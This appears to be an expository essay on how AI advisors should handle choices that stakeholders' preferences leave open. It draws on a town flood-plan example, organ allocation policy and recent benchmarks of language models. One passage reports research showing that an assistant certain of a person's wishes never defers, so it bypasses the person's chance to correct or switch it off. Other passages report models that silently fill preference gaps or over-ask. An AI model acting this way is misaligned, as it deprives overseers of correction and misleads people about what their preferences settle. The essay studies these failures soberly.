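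Sen also showed in 1970 that rough comparisons between people can fill many of the gaps. We can conclude that burning Rome made things worse overall without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with the suffering of other Romans. Suppose the town's groups can't agree on how much each should count, but accept that none should count more than twice as much as any other. Wetland then has the highest weighted sum whatever weights they choose within that limit. Its lead is smallest when homeowners count twice as much as each of the other groups, when it leads Wall by 261 to 260. The groups can therefore leave their exact weights open, though they still have to accept that adding up values is the right method.

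### When a missing preference doesn't affect the vote

In 2005 the voting theorists Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang proposed checking whether a gap in someone's ranking affects who wins by considering every way of completing the unfinished ballots. An option is a necessary winner if it wins under every completion and a possible winner if it wins under at least one.

Suppose the taxpayers put Pumps first and Dykes last but can't rank Wall against Wetland. Pumps still beats each rival by two groups to one, however the taxpayers might rank those two. It is therefore the necessary winner under pairwise majority, and the advisor doesn't need to ask them to choose between the two.

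A different gap could change the result. Suppose the conservationists put Wetland first and Dykes last but can't rank Pumps against Wall. Pumps wins only if they would put it above Wall. If they would put Wall higher, Wall beats Pumps, Pumps beats Wetland and Wetland beats Wall, so no plan wins. Until they rank the two, Pumps is a possible winner but not a necessary one, and the advisor should ask them about that pair. With many options, checking for possible and necessary winners can take a lot of computing. Under some common rules, including ones that award points for each place on a ballot, possible winners are much harder to find than necessary ones.

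An advisor can safely report a necessary winner whether the missing preference is hidden or doesn't exist, because no answer could change the result. It should be more cautious about reporting a possible winner. If the conservationists have no ranking of Pumps and Wall, a win for Pumps would depend on a preference that nobody holds.

### The case for refusing to combine preferences

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, take Chang's idea of options that are on a par and apply it to choices that involve several stakeholders. They argue that such choices are inherently political, because stakeholders differ in their interests, their power and even how they define the problem. Developers should identify these choices early and give the people affected a way to settle them, rather than making the choices on their behalf.

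The argument depends on distinguishing normative uncertainty, where the right standard exists but the system hasn't learned it yet, from normative indeterminacy, where no standard or consensus exists yet, so more data about people's preferences will not reveal one. If the town's dispute is a case of indeterminacy, an advisor that averages the groups' weights has set a policy, even if it describes the result as a finding. Dobbe and colleagues also value dissent as evidence that a system's current specification needs to change. Averaging tends to hide dissent. For example, the town's combined weight of 20% on habitat doesn't show that one group wanted 40% and two wanted 10% each.

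In 2019, Peter Eckersley based a more mathematical argument on theorems showing that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy several strong moral intuitions at once. He concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use an objective function that ranks every pair of outcomes, and should instead use partial rankings or probabilities over several complete rankings. The theorems mostly concern choices that affect how many people will live and how well off they will be, so they apply less directly to a town choosing between a wall and a wetland. They also rule out only complete rankings that satisfy every intuition, so the council might still use a complete ranking if it knowingly gave up one of the intuitions.

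### The case against refusal

If the advisor declines to combine the groups' preferences, the town still ends up with some flood defence, even if it is just the old dykes as they are. Every group prefers three of the plans to raising those dykes, and presumably to leaving them alone. But if the council will build nothing until all three groups agree, each group can hold out for its favourite. Giving every group a veto therefore favours those least harmed by delay. Homeowners are in the weakest position because they will be flooded while the groups negotiate.

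If the advisor refuses to combine preferences, the choice can also fall to whoever is already powerful, as it did when the states deadlocked over the Colorado River. The mayor may pick a plan without explaining how much weight each group received, which would give the groups less to challenge than if the advisor had published a sum of their preferences.

Vetoes do protect people whom a simple sum would harm. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that could merge their transplant waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, so every region could gain. But when regions differ, a rule that treats all patients equally often takes so many organs from regions with a high supply that they would do better on their own. Okada proposes a method for finding efficient rules under which each region does at least about as well as it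 would alone. This compromise makes sense where a party can leave, but it helps less in the flood example, where a homeowner can't opt out of the town's defences. It also treats the existing division of organs as a fair starting point.

Dobbe and colleagues could accept much of this, because they object to developers choosing the weights, not to choosing weights at all. It is harder to know what to do when the people affected have no working procedure for choosing the weights.

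### Who gets the liver?

US transplant policy provides a real test. When a donor dies, a rule determines which patient on the waiting list is offered the liver first. Sending it further can save someone sicker, but the journey takes longer and costs more. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, used records from 2010 and 2011 to simulate seven kinds of rule. One of them ranks most patients by

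score = urgency − λ × distance,

where λ sets how much distance counts. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 500 miles away, and another has an urgency of 30 and is 100 miles away. If λ is 0.01, the sicker patient comes first by 30 to 29. If it is 0.02, the nearer patient comes first by 28 to 25.

The researchers compared the rules on deaths, transport and differences in access between regions, among other outcomes. According to Wang, they examined hundreds of configurations, identified the dominated ones, and left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

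This supports part of the case for refusal. The analysts could eliminate bad rules without deciding how many deaths a fairer distribution between regions would justify. Their work still involved value judgements, since they chose which outcomes to measure. Mapping the trade-offs also did not prevent later disputes. In February 2020 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US system, introduced a rule based on circles of fixed size around the donor's hospital. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* reports criticism that this ignores population, since a circle around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region while one around Salt Lake City covers mostly sparsely populated land. Bertsimas and colleagues had also simulated circles sized by population.

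For lungs, some of the same researchers helped to choose the weights. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, worked with an OPTN committee on a score with six components. They simulated 10,000 sets of weights and used the results to predict 47 outcomes. Committee members could then say which outcomes they wanted and see which weights would come closest, instead of debating percentages in the abstract. The committee proposed these weights:

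| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 25% |
| Survival after a transplant | 25% |
| Priority for children | 20% |
| Biological disadvantages, such as a blood type that is hard to match | 15% |
| Ease of getting the organ to the patient | 10% |
| Having been a living donor | 5% |

The OPTN's board approved the policy in December 2021, after a public comment period, and it took effect in March 2023. Papalexopoulos and colleagues predicted about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list than under the old rules. A separate simulation predicted about 40% fewer deaths, but also fewer transplants for patients aged 65 or over. A rule that required every group to gain would probably have blocked the change.

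The analysts made a value judgment when they recommended a 10% weight for ease of transport. They chose 10% because, below that weight, each extra mile the lungs travelled prevented fewer additional deaths. The simulation can locate that point but can't determine whether preventing the remaining deaths is worth the extra travel. A committee with the authority to decide accepted the recommendation after independent checks, and that justifies the 10% better than the shape of the curve does.

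Livers were supposed to get a similar score next, and the liver committee began work on it in December 2021. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to help rank the components using the Analytic Hierarchy Process. McDermott and Balfour (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024*, describe a plan to choose the desired outcomes first and then search for weights, but the committee had not settled on any weights by then. In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, told the network to pause this work. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) explains that the network first had to deal with organs being allocated out of the order that the rules require. Committee members were told that the pause was not a cancellation, according to the OPTN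 (2025) summary of their meeting, but HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) still made further work conditional on fixing the out-of-order allocation.

A dispute about weights didn't cause the pause, so the pause isn't evidence that choosing them is hopeless. But surgeons kept transplanting livers during the pause, and the existing rule, which has its own trade-offs, determined who was offered them first.

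### Several rules, or a rule the group has chosen

An advisor can go further than unanimity without choosing a single rule for the town by applying several rules and reporting where they agree. The table adds two rules to the ones above. The first is a points vote, which gives a plan three points for each group that ranks it first, two for each that ranks it second and one for each that ranks it third. The second ranks plans by their value to the group that likes them least.

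| Rule | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of values | Wetland | Pumps | Wall | Dykes |
| Pairwise majority | Pumps | Wetland | Wall | Dykes |
| Points vote | Pumps | Wetland | Wall | Dykes |
| Least satisfied group | Wetland | Pumps | Wall | Dykes |

All four rules put Wall third, so the advisor could report that the choice is between Wetland and Pumps, which is more useful than reporting only that Dykes is out. All four also treat the groups as equals, an assumption the homeowners should examine closely because they put Wall first. If homeowners make up 60% of the residents and the town counts people instead of groups, Wall wins a majority vote. The advisor should therefore state who counts as a voter, and include any rule that a group seriously proposes.

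The other intermediate position is to combine preferences only when the group has authorised it and has chosen the rule. The lung committee comes close to this, since it had a legal role, took public comment and needed a board that could reject its proposal to approve it. For the town, the council's ordinary voting procedure may be enough. Ideally the council would choose the rule before seeing which plan it favours, so that nobody can pick a rule to get the plan they want. The lung committee instead examined the predicted outcomes while choosing its weights. That can be reasonable when people can't tell what a weight means until they see its effects, but it makes a public record of the reasons more important.

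Even with a mandate, the groups may still dispute who has the right to choose the rule, and an advisor can't settle that with another vote. If the council has legal authority, the advisor can apply the council's rule and record the objections. If no one has that authority, the advisor should keep the groups' preferences separate, say which plans every group rejects, and explain what will happen to the town if no one decides.

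## Can AI systems tell when preferences leave the answer open?

An advisor must notice that the stakeholders' preferences do not settle the choice before it can respond by offering a shortlist, asking another question or declining to rank the plans. A council member who can't choose between Wall and Wetland usually knows it and can say so. An AI system may not notice, partly because the usual training method discards the difference between a tie, a doubt and a missing ranking. In several recent tests, models filled such gaps without saying so. In the newest test, they more often asked for help they did not need.

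### What a forced choice leaves out

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score each answer with a single number. The developers then train the first model to write answers that score high. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the person usually has to pick one. The record then looks the same whether they preferred that answer, found both equally good or could not rank them.

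Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the formula that most often connects choices to numbers. It assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher number but sometimes slip. For two options, the probability of choosing A is

exp(βu(A)) / [exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B))],

where u is the number given to each option and β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is zero, the person chooses at random.

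Suppose 100 residents have to choose between Wall and Wetland, and 50 choose each. The formula gives both plans the same number whether the residents were all indifferent and tossed coins, were all unable to rank the plans and ticked a box to finish the form, or formed two camps with firm and opposite views.

The small improvement test can tell the first case from the other two, but a model with one number per plan predicts the same result in all three. Suppose 95 of the 100 residents choose Wall+, the slightly cheaper wall, over Wall, and the other five choose Wall by mistake. With β set to 1, Wall+'s number must be about 2.9 higher than Wall's. Wetland has the same number as Wall, so the formula predicts that 95 residents would also choose Wall+ over Wetland. That prediction is right if the residents were indifferent, but if they had no ranking or belonged to two camps, about half would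 still choose Wetland. Asking them to compare Wall+ with Wetland would reveal the error, but no single set of numbers could then fit the results of all three comparisons.

Tan and colleagues suggest giving each option several numbers or a range instead of a single reward number. They also propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines these evaluations as far as they can, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked, whereas using a single reward number assumes that people always rank them all.

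### How a consistent person comes to look careless

Benavoli and colleagues study an AI assistant that learns from someone who must choose despite having two utility functions. They assume the person combines the two functions with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. How much the result varies depends on the pair of options.

A resident who cares about safety and habitat might put about 70% of the weight on safety, give or take five percentage points. Wall leads Wetland by 30 points on safety and trails by 70 on habitat. At a safety weight of 70%, both plans score 69. Wall leads by five points at 75%, and Wetland leads by five at 65%, so the resident will pick Wall on some days and Wetland on others. The same resident will always pick Wetland over Dykes, because Wetland is ahead on both criteria. An assistant that assumes a single utility function will conclude that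 the resident makes mistakes on some questions and not on others. This variation in weights could help explain why Nielsen and Rigotti's participants reversed themselves most often on the questions that others answered with "I don't know".

The apparent mistakes can give the assistant a reason not to consult the person. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the assistant can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may accept the proposal or switch the assistant off. If the assistant is certain what the person wants and also believes that the person makes mistakes, deferring is never its best choice, since the person's decision could only make things worse. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Assistants that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility function never deferred, unlike those that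 tracked their uncertainty.

Benavoli and colleagues would let people report that they can't choose, and would give the assistant a vector-valued payoff, with a separate number for each of the person's utility functions. If the person's choices are consistent in this wider sense, deferring is never dominated, which removes a false reason for ignoring the person. But when the utility functions conflict, the theory can leave acting, waiting and deferring unranked, so it does not determine which the assistant should do.

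A "can't choose" button is also ambiguous. Someone with a single utility function may press it because the difference between two options is too small to notice. Benavoli and colleagues treat this as a limit of perception, distinct from having several utility functions. An advisor could tell the two apart by offering larger improvements to one option. If a resident notices any difference above five points but can't choose between two plans, the plans are at most five points apart, so adding more than ten points to either one will make the resident prefer it. With several utility functions, a much larger improvement can still leave the plans unranked. Under the town's agreement, Wall could gain 30 points on both affordability and habitat and still be unranked against Wetland.

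### The Identification Problem

In a version of the paper presented in 2026, Wang argues that better data would not be enough, because AI agents look for the optimal option and a choice is hard precisely when the options have no ranking. The Identification Problem is that current agents cannot tell unranked options from options that are equal or that the person clearly ranks. Agents with several objectives usually rely on one of two methods, and Wang finds that neither can make this distinction.

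A weighted sum ranks every option because it gives each one a number. Self-driving cars choose their path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios, and Wang points out that nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgement about risk.

The other method lists the Pareto front, which contains every option that no other option dominates. For the town, these are Wall, Wetland and Pumps. The list is correct, but two options can both be on it for very different reasons:

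| Two plans, neither dominating the other | Person comparing them | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland, and an imagined wall scoring 90, 58 and 88 | Anyone who puts safety first | The wall is clearly preferred |
| Wetland and Wall | A member who gives safety and affordability half the weight each | Equal |
| Wetland and Wall | A member with no view on the weights beyond the town's agreement | Unranked |

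Wang also rejects entropy as a shortcut, because an even spread of probabilities over the options could mean that they are tied, that they are unranked, or that the system lacks information. Wang argues that training a language model on a list of written principles doesn't solve the problem either, because it still turns the trade-offs between principles into a single reward.

To show why this matters, Wang imagines a panel of ethicists who agree completely about which values count and are certain that no single set of exact weights is correct. They still find some choices hard. An AI system with exact weights would find none of them hard, and so would not share the panel's values. Wang concedes that ordinary software has the same limitation and that people seem happy with it. The limitation matters more for AI agents because they do more varied work with less supervision. Even so, a self-driving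 car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous.

The argument is strongest for AI systems that make choices themselves. A language model advising the council produces text rather than maximising the town's safety or habitat, and it could learn to write "the council has no ranking of these plans" when that is true. Wang accepts this in principle but doubts that anyone could collect the training data, because few people can reliably distinguish an unranked pair from a tie or from uncertainty. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment is a little more encouraging, since ordinary participants used the "equal" and "I don't know" buttons differently. But participants could choose "I don't know" either because they were unsure of their ranking or because they had none, so anyone collecting the data would need to ask follow-up questions.

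### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang's proposal builds on the idea that several rankings can be permissible at once. The AI system would contain several reward models, each with slightly different weights. If they all scored the same option highest, the system would report a preference. If they all scored the options equally, it would report indifference, and if they ranked the options differently, it would report a hard choice. After a small improvement to one option, the models would often still rank the options differently, as the small improvement test requires. This is the unanimity rule with reward models in place of weightings. Wang describes the proposal as a conceptual exploration and did not build or test the system.

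For the flood plans, four reward models with weights at the corners of the admissible region would show that the choice between Wall, Wetland and Pumps is hard. If the developer instead used models that put between 45% and 55% of the weight on safety and split the rest equally, all of them would score Wetland highest, and the system would report a preference that the residents never expressed. Agreement among the models therefore means little unless the range of weights comes from the residents.

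An advisor using the ensemble could also mistake a tie for a hard choice. For the member who weighs safety and affordability equally, Wall and Wetland tie at 60. Two reward models that put 49% and 51% of the weight on safety would rank the plans in opposite orders. The advisor could catch this error by comparing Wall+ with Wetland, since both models would rank Wall+ higher.

Reward models trained on the same forced choices may disagree only because of accidents in training, which shows uncertainty about the data rather than a gap in anyone's preferences. Wang contrasts the ensemble, which assumes that no set of weights is correct, with robust optimisation, which assumes that one set is correct but unknown. Both can use the same arithmetic, so the council could not tell from the system's output alone whether to look for more information.

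### Questions that the stated preferences don't answer

Researchers can test whether language models can recognise a gap without such machinery. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) compared questions that a set of preferences settles with similar questions that it leaves open. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, they must prefer a to c, but nothing follows about a and some other option d. The researchers put each type of question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They counted a model's response to an open question as correct only if it indicated that the answer could not be determined.

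The models were far less accurate on the undetermined questions than on the determined ones, and in several settings their accuracy on the undetermined questions was close to zero. The gap was smallest when an item was visibly missing from a list and largest when nothing was missing and the model had to work out that the preferences implied no answer.

When a ranking of individual items didn't settle which of two bundles was preferred, all four models instead followed a lexicographic rule on almost every pair, comparing the best item in each bundle first. Suppose a resident ranks four small projects in this order: a footbridge, a playground, street trees and benches. This ranking doesn't settle whether the resident prefers the footbridge and benches or the playground and trees, because the first bundle has both the best project and the worst, so neither is better item by item. The lexicographic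 rule picks the footbridge and benches because the footbridge ranks above the playground. The models followed this rule even when the other bundle contained 20 items and the favoured one contained a single item.

The lexicographic rule is one way to complete a resident's preferences, like equal weights or minimax regret, and the resident might well accept it if asked. But the models' answers seldom stated that they assumed this rule. To check whether strict marking explained the poor scores, Hosseini and colleagues accepted answers that stated their assumption, and the gap hardly changed.

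The models erred in different directions. For some questions, they had to decide whether a list of comparisons formed a chain from one item to another. When no chain existed, Claude and Gemini often ranked the two items anyway, sometimes by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call the items incomparable, so they did well on questions where no chain existed and badly on those where one did.

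Changing the prompt only partly helped. A multiple-choice format that included "there is not enough information to decide" produced the largest gains. On the chain questions, it helped Gemini but led Claude to choose that option even when the answer was available. Telling the models not to make assumptions did not reliably fix the problem. Letting them write and run code removed the errors caused by long lists, but they always answered the undetermined bundle and ranking questions incorrectly because they wrote the assumption into the program. Better computing skill alone may therefore not stop models from making such assumptions.

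Hosseini and colleagues tested models on matching problems where preferences were complete but the requested solution might not exist. The models had to match people or objects so that nobody could do better by rearranging the matches in certain ways. Telling the models that they could report "no solution" helped them recognise impossible cases, but it also made them declare solvable cases impossible.

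### When doctors disagree and models don't

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions on which reasonable people disagree, unlike logic puzzles, which have clear answers. Its benchmark, VALUEPRISM, contains 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. Choosing one, such as detaining a patient in a psychiatric emergency, favours some of four values at the expense of others: the patient's autonomy, the patient's good, avoiding harm, and justice. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed.

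Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered every case once, and 12 language models answered every case ten times. For each case, the researchers calculated the entropy of the answers. If a share p of the answers favours the first recommendation,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy across cases was 0. For the physicians, it was 0.855, the entropy of an 18-to-7 split.

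The physicians' entropy reflects differences between 25 people, while a model's reflects differences between ten answers from one system. A single physician might also give the same answer ten times. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model and each physician gave to the four values, and found that the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. But a patient who uses only one model gets one set of priorities. Four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy a weight of only 6–13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

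Giving random answers in proportion to the physicians' votes would not help a patient. A good advisor could give the same response every time, as long as that response explained that the choice depended on the patient's priorities. The models partly met this standard, because their explanations mentioned most of the values on both sides, with an average coverage score of 0.86 out of 1. But they then chose a side, and they were no more likely to vary their answer on cases that divided the physicians than on other cases.

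The original prompt told the models to choose, so Chandak and colleagues removed that instruction and tested them again. About 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options. This second test is better evidence of over-commitment, but the dilemmas themselves still encourage an answer because they make the decision difficult to postpone, already state what the patient or a representative wants, and leave no room for a conversation. The study therefore can't show whether the same models would have asked a patient about their priorities if they had been able to.

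An earlier study, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion for everyday moral questions. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had models judge each one as many times as human commenters had. When commenters largely agreed, the models' verdicts matched theirs well. When commenters were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, and the models often settled on one verdict.

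The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values made up 81.6% of all the values the models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the human ones. When Russo and colleagues prompted the models with sets of values that people typically raise on each topic, their measure of alignment improved by 64%. An advisor that mentions few values may never raise the one that makes a stakeholder hesitate. However, commenters on one forum don't represent people in general, and a split among them doesn't mean that any one of them was undecided.

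### When a gap doesn't matter

Noticing a gap is only half of the task, because many gaps make no difference to the decision. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested both halves with a precise rule. For each admissible way p of filling in the missing preferences, let Γ(p) be the set of acceptable actions. The AI system should then do one of three things:

- Act, if at least one action belongs to Γ(p) for every p.
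- Ask, if every Γ(p) contains an action but no action belongs to all of them.
- Propose a repair, if the requirements rule out every action. The repair must be the cheapest permitted change to the requirements, and the system must also name an action that the change allows.

The same rule applies to a group that hasn't settled on an objective, with admissible objectives in place of preferences. The rule generalises the concept of a necessary winner in voting.

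In one of the paper's examples, four people are choosing a flat to share. They want to minimise the worst rank that any of them gives to the chosen flat.

| Resident | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat 4 | Flat 3 | Flat 1 | Flat 2 |
| 2 | Flat 4 | Flat 2 | Flat 1 | Flat 3 |
| 3 | Flat 1 | Flat 3 | Flat 2 | Flat 4 |
| 4 | Flat 2 | Flat 4 | Flat 1 | Flat 3 |

Flat 1 is the best choice because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is someone's last choice. Suppose the system has no data on whether Resident 1 prefers Flat 1 or Flat 3. Flat 1 will be second or third in Resident 1's ranking either way, so it still wins and the system should act. Now suppose the missing comparison is between Flat 1 and Flat 2 instead. If Resident 1 prefers Flat 2, Flat 1 drops to last in Resident 1's ranking and Flat 2 wins, so the system should ask.

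The same applies when the group hasn't settled on an objective. Flat 4 has the most first places and the best total of ranks, so a group undecided between those two objectives can take it without further discussion. If the group might also want to minimise the worst rank, Flat 1 becomes a candidate and the system should ask which objective applies. If no flat meets both the rent limit and the commuting limit, asking about preferences won't help, and the group has to relax one of the limits.

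The benchmark pairs tasks in this way so that the same kind of gap matters in one and not in the other. A system that always intervened could get half of the single decisions right but no complete pair. Li and colleagues gave models 4,320 tasks about flats, meetings, the allocation of objects and the matching of two groups. Half of the tasks called for action. The results for three of the models were as follows:

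| Model | Single decisions correct | Matched pairs correct | Errors where acting was warranted | Errors where asking or repairing was warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 303 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 244 | 123 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 87.2% | 76.4% | 468 | 83 |

GPT-6-Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks where it already had enough information to act. It almost always identified the tasks that needed a question or repair, but it was wrong on 14% of the tasks that needed neither. Its lower score on pairs is about what independent errors on the two halves of each pair would produce, so it doesn't indicate a separate weakness. The pair score is still a better measure of how often the model can tell the two situations apart.

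### What stating the answer format changed

GPT-6-Astra often made the correct decision without giving a usable answer. Under the original instructions, only about half of its responses also contained an action, question or repair that the automatic checker accepted. The model correctly chose to propose a repair in all 720 tasks that needed one, but every response failed because it left out the resulting action or put it in the wrong place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions did not consistently specify where to put the action.

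They therefore gave the models 2,160 of the tasks again with clearer instructions. One version listed the possible decisions and what each answer had to contain. Another also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each way of completing the preferences. GPT-6-Astra's results were:

| Instructions | Single decisions correct | Matched pairs correct | Decision and content both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
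| Original | 92.6% | 85.7% | 50.8% |
| Required content stated | 94.6% | 89.2% | 94.4% |
| Required content and evidence | 97.6% | 95.2% | 97.5% |

Most of the jump in the last column reflects better reporting. But the decisions improved too, probably because listing the best action under each possibility makes a model carry out the check that the rule requires. Claude and Gemini also improved overall. Other kinds of help were less reliable. When the researchers offered four possible answers to choose from, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini did better, but Claude's accuracy on single decisions fell from 90.6% to 83.4%. A reminder that intervention was available made little difference.

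As an easy precaution, developers of an AI advisor to a town council can require it to list which plan would win under each possible answer before it asks the council a question. The council can then use the list to check whether the question is needed.

### Too quick to answer and too quick to ask

The models that Hosseini and colleagues tested answered questions that had no answer, while those that Li and colleagues tested asked for help when they could have acted. These seemingly opposite errors could both arise if models respond to how a problem looks and don't reliably work out whether missing information matters. In the bundle questions, the ranking of individual items looks complete, so the model gets no cue to stop. In the flat-sharing tasks, the model is told that a comparison is missing and that it may ask for help, so asking seems the natural reply.

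Other results support this explanation. In Hosseini and colleagues' own study, giving models the option to decline moved some of them from answering too often to declining too often. The explanation is probably incomplete, though. Li and colleagues built another set of pairs in which both tasks shared selected surface features, so those features could not reveal the right decision. GPT-6-Astra got 77% of these pairs right under the original instructions and 98% when the instructions stated the required content. Performance evidently depends on how a model has to answer as well as on how the problem looks.

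The models also belong to different generations, and none took all of these tests. Newer versions have replaced GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were tested on VALUEPRISM. Russo and colleagues used even older models, such as GPT-4o mini. GPT-6-Astra is much more recent, but OpenAI has since released a successor to it too. Newer models may have learned to spot undetermined questions and become too cautious in the process. Running the bundle questions on GPT-6-Astra would help show whether that happened. Until then, developers should test an advisor for both errors, because reducing one can increase the other.

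None of these tests includes a stakeholder who is asked for a preference and doesn't have one. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the system can always obtain a missing comparison by asking. If Resident 1 replied "I really can't rank those two flats", the rule would require the system to ask again. An advisor to the undecided council would also need to be able to report the plans as unranked and stop asking.

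## What form should the advice take?

An advisor that has stopped asking questions still has to advise the council. The table has a two-sentence sample of each of five forms the advice could take, all based on the residents' one agreement about safety.

| Form | What the advisor might write |
|---|---|
| Single verdict | Build the wetland. It is the best plan for the town. |
| Shortlist | Consider Wall, Wetland and Pumps, because each comes first under some weighting that fits what the residents agreed. Drop Dykes, which Wetland and Pumps beat on every criterion. |
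| Conditional recommendation | If safety carries at least 70% of the weight, choose Wall. If it carries half or less, choose Wetland when habitat carries at least 14% and Pumps when habitat carries at most 12%. |
| Labelled compromise | Pumps has the smallest maximum regret, since it never falls more than 20 points short of the best plan. The residents haven't chosen this rule, and equal weights would favour Wetland. |
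| Refusal to rank | I can't rank Wall, Wetland and Pumps, because the residents haven't settled how much safety should count against cost and habitat. Better data on the plans won't settle that, so the council has to. |

An advisor that gives the verdict falsely claims that the town's preferences put Wetland first. It also hides the weights it used, so a resident who would reject them can't object. A verdict is the right form when one plan wins under every admissible weighting, as Wall would if the residents gave safety 70% of the weight. It can also be right when there is no time to deliberate, such as when the river is rising and the only crew needs to know which of two streets to sandbag.

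With the shortlist, the advisor claims only what it can defend to every resident. But the list omits the fact that Pumps wins under far fewer weightings than Wetland, gives no reasons for choosing either, and leaves most of the work to the council. This approach suits an expensive plan the town can't easily undo, if the council has months to decide and staff to help, but it works much less well for a patient who received a diagnosis this morning. A line on the priorities each option serves would make the list easier to use.

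The conditional recommendation lets residents with different priorities each find their own answer, so it is most useful when they have such priorities or expect to form them before the decision is due. A resident who can't put a number on safety can't use it until the advisor turns the 70% into a choice between concrete schemes. The sample also doesn't cover weightings that give safety between 50% and 70% of the weight, where any of the three plans can win. If all the admissible weightings count equally, 48% of them fall in that range. An advisor that wrote only the sentence about Wall would cover 27% of them.

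A compromise helps when the council must act before it has settled its priorities and can't reverse a mistake, because minimax regret limits how bad the mistake can be. If the town could rent pumps for a season, it could try them instead. Labelling the plan a compromise may not explain why the advisor chose that rule, and the choice matters because each of the three plans wins under some rule. The advisor should therefore mention a rule that gives a different answer, as the sample does.

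The refusal is accurate, but on its own it leaves out the case against Dykes and the downside of waiting, which is that the town keeps its old defences in the meantime. A refusal fits best when nobody has the authority to combine the residents' preferences. Even then, the advisor can attach the shortlist.

### Who settles a hard choice?

The shortlist and the refusal both leave the final choice to the council. This fits Chang's view that people settle hard choices by committing themselves to an option. Wang also thinks that people can form a preference where they had none by deliberating, without learning new facts, and uses the word "resolve" only for this. Someone who tosses a coin selects an option but still has no preference between the two. If Sartre's student decided through deliberation to join the Free French, the decision would have changed him in a way that a coin toss could not.

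Wang argues that even if a current AI agent recognised a hard choice, it couldn't revise its own objectives as people revise theirs. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. Some systems do modify their own reward models, but only within learning procedures that people designed to serve human purposes. Wang is describing current technology and doesn't try to prove that the limit is permanent. For now, an agent facing a hard choice can hand it to a person or pick arbitrarily.

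Picking is fine when little is at stake. Wang's example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. A random choice is quick, takes little effort and may also be fairer. It seems wrong for a choice like the student's, and Wang adds that randomising cuts the link between an agent's internal states and what it does. That would weaken any case for holding the agent accountable, though most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all.

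Wang reports that Chang prefers agents to hand hard choices back to people. This fails when decisions come too fast, as they do in driving or automated trading, which might be a reason to build agents that can resolve hard choices themselves. But an agent that rewrote its own objectives could drift away from human ones and become harder to interpret, and people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. Wang sets out these considerations without reaching a verdict.

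People can sometimes keep control of fast decisions by settling the trade-off beforehand. When a donor liver becomes available, a formula ranks the patients immediately, but people chose that formula long before. Similarly, the council can decide in the spring which streets to protect first, since it can't vote each time the water rises.

Wang's argument is about systems that make decisions, whereas an advisor can in principle hand every hard choice back to the people it advises. But whether people resolve those choices themselves depends on how they use the advice. If a council approves whatever plan the advisor names, the advisor has picked the plan and the council has not committed itself to anything in Chang's sense.

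### How people might use a list

The closest research on shortlists concerns prediction sets. A system that identifies the animal in a photograph can list several species instead of one, chosen so that the list includes the right species, say, 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that such a list doesn't show which entries are more credible. It also distinguishes people who use the list to check a judgement they have already made from people who use it to narrow down their options. A council member who already favours Wall might check only whether Wall is on the shortlist, and learn nothing about Wetland.

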